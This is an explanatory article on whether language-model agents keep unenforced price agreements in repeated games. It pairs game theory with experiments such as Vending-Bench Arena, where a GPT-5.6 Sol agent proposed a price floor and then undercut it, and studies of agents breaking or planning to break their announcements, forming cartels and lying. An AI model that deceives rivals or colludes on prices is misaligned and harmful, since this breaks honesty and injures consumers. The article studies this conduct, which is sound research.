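# Whether language-model agents keep non-binding commitments in repeated competitive games

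## What a non-binding commitment is, and how it can be tested

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes a series of actions and receives the result of each before taking the next. An action might be setting a price, choosing a move or sending a message. Agents selling in the same market can tell each other what they plan to charge and agree on a price. A promise to charge that price is a non-binding commitment if the agent gives up nothing by making it and no court, platform or other outsider will enforce it.

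The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia reported that, in a simulated vending machine market, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Its rivals accepted, and it then sold at $2.14. The water sales of one rival, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, fell to zero overnight, and that agent lowered its price to $2.14 the next day.

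This episode raises three separate questions. The first is how an agent responds to a rival's price cut. Opus matched the cut, but a seller that had never agreed to anything would have done the same, so we can learn little about the agreement from the match. The second is whether an agent keeps its agreement, and Sol did not. The third is whether the other agents should have relied on Sol's word. That depends on what they knew when they accepted, so they may have been right to trust Sol even though it later broke the agreement.

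### What the agents have in front of them

An agent can react only to the text it receives. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-seller version of the vending simulation, that text begins with a standing instruction (the system prompt) that gives the agent a name, an employer and a goal. The goal is to make money, and only the bank balance after one simulated year counts. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, and keeps notes and reminders for itself. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so an agreement made in the spring may affect what the agent does in the autumn only if the agent wrote it down.

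The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can write to each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. They could also complain to a nominal management, but according to Inc. Russia, it accepted the complaints and never stepped in, so there was no external enforcement.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents only set one price per period for 300 periods. After each period, an agent learned every seller's price and its own sales and profit. The instructions, written in ordinary language, were to pursue long-term profit. They included no formula for demand and did not mention that the competitor was a computer. The agents could not send messages, so they could not make promises.

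### One round and many

The standard way to think about this is game theory, which studies situations where each party's result depends on what the others choose. Suppose two sellers offer similar drinks, and each pays $1 a bottle. Each week, a seller's number of buyers is 400, minus 200 for every dollar of its own price, plus 100 for every dollar of the other's price. If both charge $2.00, neither can earn more that week by changing only its own price. This is the competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash price. If one owner controlled both sellers, it would earn the most in total by charging $2.50, the monopoly price. Any price above $2.00 is supracompetitive.

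Here is what each seller earns in a week if it can choose only between those two prices:

| | Seller B charges $2.50 | Seller B charges $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A charges $2.50** | A earns $225, B earns $225 | A earns $150, B earns $250 |
| **Seller A charges $2.00** | A earns $250, B earns $150 | A earns $200, B earns $200 |

A earns $25 more by charging $2.00 instead of $2.50 if B charges $2.50, and $50 more if B charges $2.00. So A should charge $2.00 whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with $200 each, when they could have had $225 each by both charging $2.50. Any game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better to confess whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept quiet.

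Real sellers can choose from more than two prices. In the example, the best one-week response to $2.50 is about $2.13, which brings in $253. The temptation to undercut depends on the prices available, but even more on how similar the products are. If the products are identical, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, and competition pushes the price down to roughly what the product costs to supply. The vending episode looks close to that case, since a one-cent gap was enough to wipe out Opus's water sales.

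If the sellers meet for only one week, the game is one-shot and the table describes it completely. In a repeated game, they play the same game over many rounds and can react to what happened earlier. Suppose A cuts its price to $2.00 while B is still at $2.50. The next week, B can match (go to $2.00), undercut (go below it), or punish, which means pricing low for long enough to make the cut unprofitable. A gains $25 in the week of the cut, but earns $25 less than under the old arrangement in every later week in which both charge $2.00. After two such weeks, A is worse off overall, at least if it values later weeks as much as the first. The agreement is self-enforcing when the threat of retaliation is enough to make each seller prefer to keep it.

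Suppose A writes to B before the week starts and says that it will charge $2.50. The message changes nothing in the table. Game theorists call a message like this cheap talk. It costs nothing to send, nobody enforces it, and often nobody can check it before acting. The message may be true, but A can send it whether or not it plans to cut its price.

### High prices without a promise

Prices can stay high in a market even when the sellers have no agreement to keep. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents that had no way of communicating with each other quickly reached supracompetitive prices, and the result held up in a rerun with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The price records fit a pattern in which an agent answers a rival's low price with low prices of its own for several periods, less sharply each time, and answers high prices with high ones. This is tacit collusion, in which the sellers'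 reactions to each other keep prices high without an agreement. A seller that lowers its price in such a market may start a price war, but it hasn't broken a commitment, because it never made one.

A price cartel is different because its members have explicitly agreed on prices, price floors or who sells what, so only they have a commitment to keep or break. Both kinds of market can produce the same sequence of prices, so an observer also needs the messages to tell them apart. But the messages don't show whether the agreement affected the price, since sellers who agree on $2.50 and then charge it might have charged it anyway. To measure the agreement's effect, an experimenter would have to run the same market again without messages.

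Agents can also break their commitments and still cooperate. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the Diner's Dilemma, in which the diners split the bill equally and so each has a reason to order the expensive dish. In each round, every agent announced what it would order and then ordered. Agents running Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, but nearly all cooperated. They announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average, close to the 3.00 that each agent earns when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often (96.7%) but ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00, the predicted payoff for purely self-interested players. The breach rates alone would not distinguish the two groups, and the orders alone would make the Llama group look like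 a success because they don't show the broken announcements.

### What a test has to record

Testing whether an agent kept a commitment requires knowing its exact terms. If the agreement sets a floor of $2.15, a price of $2.14 breaks it and a price of $2.30 does not, though $2.30 would break a promise to charge exactly $2.15. Testers also need to know who accepted the agreement, how long it was supposed to last, and the order of events. Opus also went below the agreed floor, but only after Sol had, so testers need to decide how to treat such replies before they count breaches.

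An experiment can test a commitment by recording an agent's promise and its later action separately. The experiment by Shi and colleagues has a clean design for this. In every round, each agent first writes a private plan that says what it intends to do and what it will announce. The agents then announce in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, and finally they all choose an action. If an agent's action differs from its announcement, it has broken its commitment. If the announcement also differed from the action it had privately planned, the breach was planned. An agent can also plan to deceive but then do what it announced, or announce honestly and then choose a different action.

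The private plan distinguishes a planned breach from a change of mind, but it is also the weakest part of the record. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is more text from the model and may not reflect the computation that produced the action, and they call their measure self-reported premeditation. The procedure may also slightly affect the result, because asking separately for an intended action and a planned announcement suggests that the two could differ. In at least one setting, though, written reasoning affected what an agent did next. When Fish and colleagues reset their pricing simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, prices were substantially higher than without the replacement.

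A smaller problem is that the experimenters' text and formula for counting planned breaches differ. The text excludes cases where the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but the formula, read literally, includes them. This makes no difference when agents have two possible actions, but it could in the three of the six games where they can choose any number from 0 to 5.

An agent can break an agreement without deciding to, because over thousands of messages it can lose track of what it said. Models also often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The same rule would work for broken agreements, by checking whether the agreement was still in the agent's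 context when it set the price.

A test must also measure what the agent would gain by breaking its commitment, because keeping a promise shows very little when breaking it would lose money. Some breaches are generous. In the games with numbers, an agent that announces a contribution of 3 tokens to a shared pool and puts in 4 counts as having broken its commitment, just like one that puts in 2. The Llama diners were generous in this way, since each gave up the dish that would have earned it more. In a small game with known payoffs, the gain is easy to calculate. In the vending market it has to be estimated, because sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week as well as on price. One could do this by resetting the simulation to the moment before the price cut, as Fish and colleagues did for a different purpose, and having the agent hold its price instead.

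A test also needs to count the commitments that agents made, not only the ones they broke. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' figures for broken truces in the vending arena: 11 for Opus 5, two for GPT and one for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It doesn't give the total number of truces each model made. The figures would allow, for example, that Opus made 110 truces and kept nine in ten, while Kimi made only one and broke it. Andon Labs also reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, so it had plenty of chances to break an agreement. The later Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, so it had no cartel agreements to keep or break. Its record is evidence about whether it joins cartels, but not about whether it would honour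 a price floor once it had agreed to one.

Each combination of model and game ran for 20 trials of 10 rounds. With five agents, the diners' game therefore produced 1,000 announcements per model, so 98.4% means 984 of them. The announcements come from 20 groups, and those within a group are not independent because the agents react to each other and to earlier rounds.

There are three views of what such tests should find. The first is that agents that meet repeatedly will keep their agreements, because a breach today costs them profit later. The second is that an unenforced promise is empty, because it changes no payoffs and an agent that plans to break it can make it as easily as one that plans to keep it. The third is that neither repetition nor the promise settles the matter, and that an agent's behavior depends on how its developer trained the model and on its instructions.

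## The view that repetition makes agreements enforce themselves

A self-enforcing agreement, which economists also call self-policing, needs no court because a seller that breaks it loses more in later rounds than it gains now. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, trace the idea to the economist George Stigler. Under their strict definition, each firm must prefer the agreed conduct because of its own profit, and must continue to prefer it over time.

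Cartels depend on repetition to enforce their agreements because price fixing is illegal and no court will uphold them. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, begin with a document from the European Commission's 1985 case against wood pulp producers. Finncell, which sold for the Finnish producers, promised to respect the Spanish firm ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE actually raised its prices in other countries. It also threatened to reconsider its sales in Spain if it learned of prices below $360. On this view, the promise would be worth little without the threat.

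The general result behind this view is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) explains that when the same players meet repeatedly with no fixed end and care enough about later rounds, any outcome can last if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. "Can last" means that no player gains by being the only one to depart from the outcome. For example, rivals who sell the same bottled water can hold a seller's profit down to zero by pricing at cost, so any price that leaves every seller some profit can last.

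In Friedman's (1971) *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, sellers charge the agreed price until someone departs from it, and from then on everyone charges the competitive price. This threat of punishment is believable because no seller can earn more by charging a different price once the others are charging the competitive one. Harsher punishments also hurt the sellers who carry them out, so those sellers need a reason to go through with them. Fudenberg and Maskin describe strategies in which the players also punish anyone who fails to punish.

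All this shows only that an agreement can last. Charging the competitive price in every round is just as stable, however patient the sellers are. As Cooper and Kühn point out, the theory doesn't include messages, and economists usually assume that the sellers have already settled on one plan among many. Friedman argued that the usual notions of "threat" make no sense in such games, and wrote of "temptation" instead. A promise changes no payoff, but it could help sellers settle on a plan by letting them all know which price to expect and what will happen after a price cut.

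### How patient a seller has to be

The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round's profit is worth relative to this round's. At 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

Let K be what a seller earns per round by keeping the agreement, D what it earns in the round when it cuts its price, and P what it earns per round once the others punish it. If the punishment never ends, keeping the agreement is worth K + δK + δ²K and so on, which adds up to K/(1 − δ). Cutting is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping pays when

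K/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (D − K)/(D − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cutting the price, and the bottom is how far the seller's profit falls when the punishment starts. In the two-price market described earlier, K was $225, D was $250 and P was $200, so each seller must value next week's profit at least half as much as this week's. If a seller can choose any price, its best cut brings in $253, and the threshold rises to about 0.53. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold as the two-price market. Cooperation becomes possible at one half, and below that the players can sustain only mutual defection.

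### What a one-cent cut costs

The vending episode can be simplified to the same form. Three sellers pay $1.50 a bottle and agree on a floor of $2.15. They split the buyers equally if they all charge the same price. Otherwise, the cheapest seller takes the whole day's demand. Keeping to the floor earns each seller a third of the 65-cent margin, or $0.217 per unit of the market's daily demand. A seller that drops to $2.14 earns 64 cents per unit, but only for one day, because its rivals see the cut and respond the next morning.

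If the rivals respond by pricing at cost permanently, the seller earns nothing from then on. Keeping the floor is worthwhile when δ is at least (0.64 − 0.217)/0.64, or about 0.66. The seller doesn't need much patience for this. If δ is the chance that the market opens again the next day, a value of 0.66 means that the market lasts about three days on average.

If the rivals instead only match the cut, all three sell at $2.14 from then on, and the seller that broke the agreement earns a third of 64 cents, or about 21.3 cents, per day. That is a third of a cent less per day than it earned under the agreement, but it gained 42 cents on the day of the cut. The threshold rises to about 0.992, which corresponds to a market that lasts 128 days on average. If the seller doesn't discount future profits at all, it takes 127 days of matching to lose what it gained, so the cut is profitable whenever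 fewer than 127 days remain.

Matching a one-cent cut therefore barely punishes it. In a market with no end date, even this weak response could be enough to deter the cut, because a firm that discounts at ordinary interest rates has a daily discount factor above 0.999. That reasoning doesn't apply to a simulation that stops after a year, or to a market that a seller expects to leave within a few months. Sol's cut to $2.14 looks like a sound business decision if Sol expected its rivals only to match it.

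The calculation assumes, among other things, that no seller runs out of stock. A real vending machine holds a limited number of bottles, so a seller that undercuts its rivals may sell out by noon and leave the afternoon's buyers to them, which makes undercutting less attractive. The calculation also assumes that all sellers have the same costs. If one seller pays its supplier only $1.30 a bottle, it can charge $1.49 while the others charge $1.50, and still earn 19 cents a bottle on the whole market. The threat of pricing at cost then deters that seller only if its discount factor is at least about 0.86.

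The weakest assumption may be that nobody cuts again after the match. At $2.14, each seller has almost as much reason to cut to $2.13 as it had to cut from $2.15. If a first cut starts a slide towards cost, the 127-day figure understates the loss from making that cut. But a seller that expects the slide to start anyway has good reason to cut first.

### Punishments that end

If punishment is permanent, a single misread price would ruin the market for good. Shorter price wars can also deter cuts. In the vending example, one day would be too short, but if the rivals price at cost for two days and then return to $2.15, the offender loses 43 cents, slightly more than the 42 cents it gained.

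| How the rivals answer a cut to $2.14 | Smallest discount factor at which keeping the floor pays |
|---|---|
| Price at cost for good | 0.66 |
| Price at cost for three days, then return to $2.15 | 0.80 |
| Price at cost for two days, then return to $2.15 | 0.985 |
| Match at $2.14 for good | 0.992 |

A price war of two days thus deters a cut slightly better than matching it for ever.

The best-known forgiving strategy is tit-for-tat, in which each player does what the other did in the previous round. In the two-price market, a seller that cuts to $2.00 for one week gains $25. The next week its rival charges $2.00, and if the seller has gone back to $2.50, it earns $150, which is $75 less than under the agreement. If both sellers follow the strategy and one slips and cuts its price, each then copies the other's last price, so they take turns cutting. They average $200 a week, no more than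 if they had never cooperated. Where sellers can choose any price, copying a rival's price is the same as matching it, which has the weakness shown in the one-cent example.

All of these punishments depend on sellers knowing that someone has cut prices. Green and Porter study firms that can't tell whether a rival has broken the agreement. The firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce, and each sees the market price but not the others' output. Demand varies randomly, so a low price may mean that somebody overproduced or that buyers stayed away. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

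In this model, no firm ever cheats and every firm knows it, but price wars still break out when demand is low. The firms have to fight them because, if low prices went unpunished, each firm would gain by secretly producing more. A price war is therefore poor evidence that someone broke an agreement, at least where sellers can't see each other's prices. In the pricing simulation of Fish and colleagues, every agent saw every price, so no agent could mistake a rival's price cut for weak demand.

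Green and Porter complain that in models like Friedman's, where everyone sees everything, the threat of punishment works so well that nobody ever observes the punishment. Agents that hold a high price for 300 rounds may be doing so because each expects to be punished for cutting it, or because they never thought of cutting it. To find out, an experimenter has to force one agent to cut its price and watch what the others do.

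### Talking again after a breach

If sellers can talk before the market opens, they can usually also talk after someone has broken the agreement. This is a problem for the view because carrying out a threat often hurts everyone. Once a seller has cut its price, the money it took is gone, and a price war costs the victims as much per day as it costs the offender. All of them would do better to forget the cut and go back to $2.15, but a seller that expects to be forgiven has no reason to keep to the floor.

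Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask which agreements survive renegotiation. They require that an agreement never lead to one future when all the players would prefer another that the same agreement provides for. A permanent return to the competitive price fails this test because both players prefer cooperation. For two players, they find that a punishment passes only if, while it lasts, the punisher earns at least as much as it did under the agreement and the offender earns less than before, even if it responds as well as it can.

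The two-price market allows such a punishment. After A cuts its price, it must charge $2.50 for a week while B charges $2.00. B earns $250 that week, more than the $225 it earns when both cooperate, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. A earns $150. A could earn $200 by charging $2.00 as well, but then the week of punishment would start again. If A values next week's earnings at least two-thirds as much as this week's, it does better to accept the punishment.

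The same device works less well with three sellers of identical drinks. Two punishers who share the market must charge at least $1.94 to earn as much as they did under the floor. At that price, the offender can undercut them at $1.93 and earn 43 cents per unit of the day's demand, about twice what it earned by keeping the agreement. So the punishers have to earn less than they did under the floor for a while, which gives them a reason each day to end the punishment early.

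### People in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn tested these ideas on 346 undergraduates recruited by e-mail at one American university. Subjects played a two-period game in pairs, choosing a low, medium or high price in each period, and then changed partners. In the first period, each subject earned 60 points if both chose high, but a subject who chose medium when the partner chose high earned 114. The second period represented the rest of a long relationship, and each subject earned 120 points if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low.

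Two subjects who cooperated throughout therefore earned 180 each. A subject who cheated in the first period earned 234 if the partner forgave, 204 if both played medium afterwards, and 144 if both played low, so only a threat to play low could make cheating unprofitable.

Everyone played ten rounds without talking, and by the tenth, 86% chose the low price in the first period. The experimenters then allowed different kinds of communication for up to ten more rounds. When subjects could only suggest first-period prices from a menu, cooperation rose at first and then collapsed. A longer menu that also let them say what should happen after a breach hardly helped, and by the last round 12% chose the high price. Subjects who could chat freely before the first period cooperated much more. Cheating increased until round 17, but cooperation then recovered, and 72% chose the high price in the final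 round.

The difference lay in what subjects threatened. Every explicit threat in the free chats was to play low, while 90% of the explicit threats that subjects picked from the menu were to play medium, which left cheating profitable. In the chat group, receiving an explicit threat lowered the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. Subjects who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, though Cooper and Kühn don't claim that the message caused this, since a subject may decide on the message and the price together. Subjects who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely to cheat, but receiving such a promise made no significant difference to whether the recipient cheated.

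The results so far support the view, but the treatment in which subjects could also chat between the two periods fits it less well. Theory predicts that cooperation will fail there because the victims will be talked out of punishing, and they often were. After one-sided cheating, at least one subject proposed the high price for the second period in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs then played it. Cheating was profitable on average, yet cooperation was higher and steadier than in any other treatment.

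Cooper and Kühn attribute this to scolding. Of the subjects whose partners cheated them, 73% scolded the partner, one of them with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Most subjects seem to have wanted to avoid being scolded. The 56 of 76 who never were cheated on only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49%, and scolding didn't reduce their cheating. In a version where subjects could renegotiate only through a menu, with no way to scold, renegotiation made little difference to cooperation.

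So money alone does not explain these results. Even in the treatment with chat only before the first period, cheating was slightly profitable on average in the last rounds, though it lost money for subjects who had sent or received an explicit threat or had promised to be trustworthy. Cooper and Kühn doubt that scolding would work as well between firms, where people may feel they owe more to their colleagues than to a competitor. These experiments also don't show whether a reproach, which a language-model agent receives as more text, would change the agent's next price.

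Talk may also add little where sellers already coordinate without it. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared laboratory markets with and without written messages. They argue that conditions that make collusion easier can also make an explicit cartel less worthwhile, because tacit coordination already tends to bring high profits. This may apply to the agents of Fish and colleagues, which reached high prices without communicating with each other.

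### What the view predicts for language-model agents

Software can learn the punishment that this view requires. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated pairs of pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error and use no language. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Language-model agents start with an advantage over these algorithms because they were trained on a great deal of text about price wars and can state a threat in words. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, applies the same logic of reward and punishment to the prices these agents set.

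If repetition holds agreements together, these agents should respond to a price cut by making the offender lose more than it gained. In the vending example, that means at least two days of selling at cost, or an equivalent loss spread over a longer period. Rivals that only match the lower price would be weak support for the view, because they leave the offender almost as well off as before. Agents that want an agreement to last should also say in advance how they will respond to a breach, and should choose a threat large enough to deter one.

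If this view is right, breaches should be rare while many rounds remain. It would count against the view if an agent broke a price floor in the first month of a year-long market while expecting its rivals to retaliate hard. The same breach would be a smaller mistake against rivals that only match the agent's lower price, because the agent would lose its gain slowly.

Breaches should cluster near the end of the game and begin earlier when the punishment is weaker. In a market that closes after 365 days, a seller gains from cutting its price only in the last two days if its rivals would respond by pricing at cost. If they would only match the cut, it gains from day 239 onwards. Both dates assume that the sellers expect no earlier breach, but a known last day gives them some reason to expect one.

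## The view that unenforced promises are empty

If sellers keep an agreement only to protect later profits, the promise itself may add nothing. A seller that cares only about its own profit keeps its word only when no other choice is more profitable. It would have set the same prices without the promise, and a rival that understands this ignores the promise. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject this as a general rule about talk, but they accept it for the prisoner's dilemma, the game two sellers play when they meet for a single week.

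### A promise for one week

Suppose A and B, the sellers in the two-price market, compete for only one week, and A writes to B that it will charge $2.50 rather than $2.00. Should B believe A?

B can first ask whether A would want to keep its promise if B believed it. If B charges $2.50, A earns $225 by keeping the promise and $250 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing when being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what it said, so A's promise is not self-committing.

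A would want B to believe the message even if it were false, because A earns more when B charges $2.50, whatever A itself charges. If A charges $2.50, it earns $225 instead of $150, and if A charges $2.00, it earns $250 instead of $200. A message is self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true, so A's message fails this test too. An honest A and a dishonest A would both send it, so if B thought beforehand that one seller in ten keeps its word, B should still think so after reading it.

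Even a B that believed A completely would still earn more by charging $2.00, so the promise can't raise B's price in either case.

People in laboratory experiments come close to treating unenforced promises as empty. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), one player in each pair sent a written note of intent before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Of 90 notes, 71 announced cooperation. According to the paper's table, 7 of those 71 senders then cooperated (the text gives 12%), as did 6 of the players who received the notes.

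An agent can break a promise without planning to deceive anyone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told agents in one-round games to maximize their payout and assigned each a public announcement. The agents departed from it in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The paper compares this to "unreflective payoff optimization". An agent that only works out its best move does not consider its promise at any step.

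### Where talk helps

A listener can rely on what a speaker says when the speaker gains from being believed only if the statement is true. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together at one of three equally good restaurants, but they are driving separately. Susan says she is going to the second one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she wants to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe her. So Roberto has good reason to rely on her message, although nobody enforces it.

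Two vending operators who would both lose by stocking the same drink can agree by email who sells water and who sells juice. If both want to sell water, each will announce water and they will still have no agreement. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk helps them coordinate partially, but that even a small conflict of interest prevents complete coordination.

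Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) concerns a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to hunt stag, because that brings 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

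Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help anyway, and Charness's experiment supports them. In his versions of the stag hunt, 95% of senders signalled the better outcome, and after that signal senders and receivers each chose the matching action about 94% of the time. Without signals, players chose it only 29% to 40% of the time. The experiment in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* gave Aumann's view more support. Both players could signal, and Charness reports that they signalled the better action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without signals.

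The order of deciding and speaking also seems to matter. When Charness made senders choose their action before writing the message, their behavior moved towards Aumann's prediction. A hunter who has already chosen to hunt rabbits can use the message only to mislead. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues asked agents for their private plan before their announcement. This is closer to deciding first, and may produce emptier announcements than if agents spoke first.

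### An invitation to collude

A proposal to keep prices high over many rounds resembles the stag hunt more than the one-week game. Farrell and Rabin describe a firm suggesting to a competitor that they both cut output, and that they return to ordinary competition if either cheats. The proposal is self-committing if the firms are patient enough, because each then prefers to follow the plan when the other does, but a firm that means to cheat also wants its rival to accept.

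In the two-price market, suppose both sellers have been charging $2.00 and earning $200 a week. Seller A proposes that both charge $2.50, and B accepts, but A stays at $2.00. A earns $250 that week, and afterward both charge $2.00. A is $50 better off than if it had never made the proposal.

Farrell and Rabin note that a harsh enough punishment would change this, because the cheater would end up worse off than under ordinary competition. Suppose B responds to the breach by selling at its cost of $1.00 for a week. Even with its best reply, A then earns only $112.50. That is $87.50 less than usual, which more than cancels the $50 gain. If A planned to cheat, it would therefore prefer that B reject the proposal, so B could take the proposal as sincere. This works only if A expects B to go through with a week of no profit.

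The vending market may not allow such a punishment. If competition there would otherwise push the price down to cost, a seller earns nothing without an agreement, and its rivals can't make it worse off. A seller that proposes a floor of $2.15 and breaks it the next day keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. On these assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol's proposal gave its rivals no evidence that Sol would keep to the floor. If prices were already well above cost, Sol had something to lose, and its proposal may have been more credible.

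### Three weeks with a known end

People who hold this view also argue against repetition as a reason to keep promises. Suppose A and B agree to charge $2.50 for three weeks, and both know that the market then closes. Backward induction means working out the last week first and reasoning back from there.

- In week 3, no later week remains in which B could respond to a price cut, so the sellers are back in the one-week game and both charge $2.00.
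- In week 2, both know that they will charge $2.00 in week 3 whatever happens now. Keeping the agreement brings no reward and breaking it brings no punishment, so both charge $2.00 again.
- In week 1, the same reasoning applies to the two weeks that follow, and the agreement fails on the first day.

Each seller earns $600 over the three weeks instead of $675. The same reasoning applies however long the game is. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which one player at a time can give up some of its own payoff to help another. If the last round is fixed and known, refusing is the only rational choice in every round. In a vending market that closes after 365 days, a seller that expects its rivals to think this way has no reason to wait until the last two days, or until day 239, to undercut them.

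Vending-Bench runs for a fixed period and scores only the final balance, so an agent gains nothing on the last day by staying on good terms with anyone. A firm that expects to trade next year still has a reason to protect those relationships. The end date and the scoring rule may therefore partly explain why an agent breaks a price floor, and the same model might keep the floor in a business with no closing date.

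The argument works only if players know when the game ends and know that the others know it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error on this point in its first version. Its models played 15 rounds and cooperated about 89% to 95% of the time up to the end, and the first version scored this against the backward-induction prediction. That prediction didn't apply because the prompts had never told the models how long the game was.

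### A little doubt about the rival

People often cooperate for a while even when they know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain how selfish players could do so if one player isn't quite sure what the other is like.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A always plays tit-for-tat. B could charge $2.50 until A cuts its price, and $2.00 from then on. If A plays tit-for-tat, B earns $25 a week more than under competition. If not, B loses at most $50, and only once. With n weeks left, B's expected gain is at least 0.1 × $25 × n − $50, which is positive when more than 20 weeks remain.

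Now suppose A is in fact selfish. If it cuts its price while B is cooperating, B learns that A is not a tit-for-tat player, and by backward induction both charge $2.00 until the market closes. A therefore earns more by imitating tit-for-tat while enough weeks remain. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects is capped at a limit that depends on the size of the doubt and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. For the two-price market with a 10% doubt, their formula implies that a selfish A is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 122 weeks remain. They warn that their bounds are loose, so cooperation could continue well past that point.

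The result holds even if B knows that A is selfish, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A cooperates in the hope of deceiving B, and B acts deceived because it benefits too. Doubt about whether a player enjoys mutual cooperation has a weaker effect. If this doubt concerns only one of the two players, both still defect throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

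In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model with people and found that it predicted their behavior well. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) ran simulations in which more profitable strategies spread. Cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it and wiped it out.

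A player has good reason to be unsure whether a language-model rival will cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in cooperation games, including ten-round games without promises. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, when no rival could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, which Affonso links to the model of Kreps and colleagues. A rival that doesn't know which of the two it faces has some reason to cooperate in the early rounds.

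All this explains how cooperation can survive, but it gives little reason to rely on a promise. The players in the 1982 model never exchange messages. Until the last rounds, a selfish seller protecting its reputation also has the same clean record as an honest one, so its rivals can't tell from the record when to stop relying on it.

### Why abler agents might be less reliable

Backward induction takes several steps of reasoning, and an agent that can't complete them may keep an agreement because it hasn't noticed that it would gain by breaking it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models, which are small and old by current standards, in a ten-round game of contributions to a shared pool. Their contributions didn't drop in the last round, even when the prompt said it was the last. On the view that unenforced promises are empty, such agents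 only look trustworthy, and a better reasoner would see the gain from breaking the agreement.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. In its own one-round games, all the recent models defected, regardless of size or extended reasoning, so its results show no such trend. In Affonso's data, larger models cooperated more within some model families. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, though the developer's identity explained more of the variation than size or reasoning ability did. A model that reasons well can also recognize the value of a good reputation, as Gemini 3 Pro perhaps did, and so may break its commitments later rather than more often.

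### Changing the payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues start from agents that care only about their own payoff. They are wary of relying on prompts or training that encourage cooperation, because these work only if users and developers choose to apply them. They prefer to change the game, and found contracts and mediators the most effective ways to do it. They accept that other remedies can work, including repeating the game with no known end.

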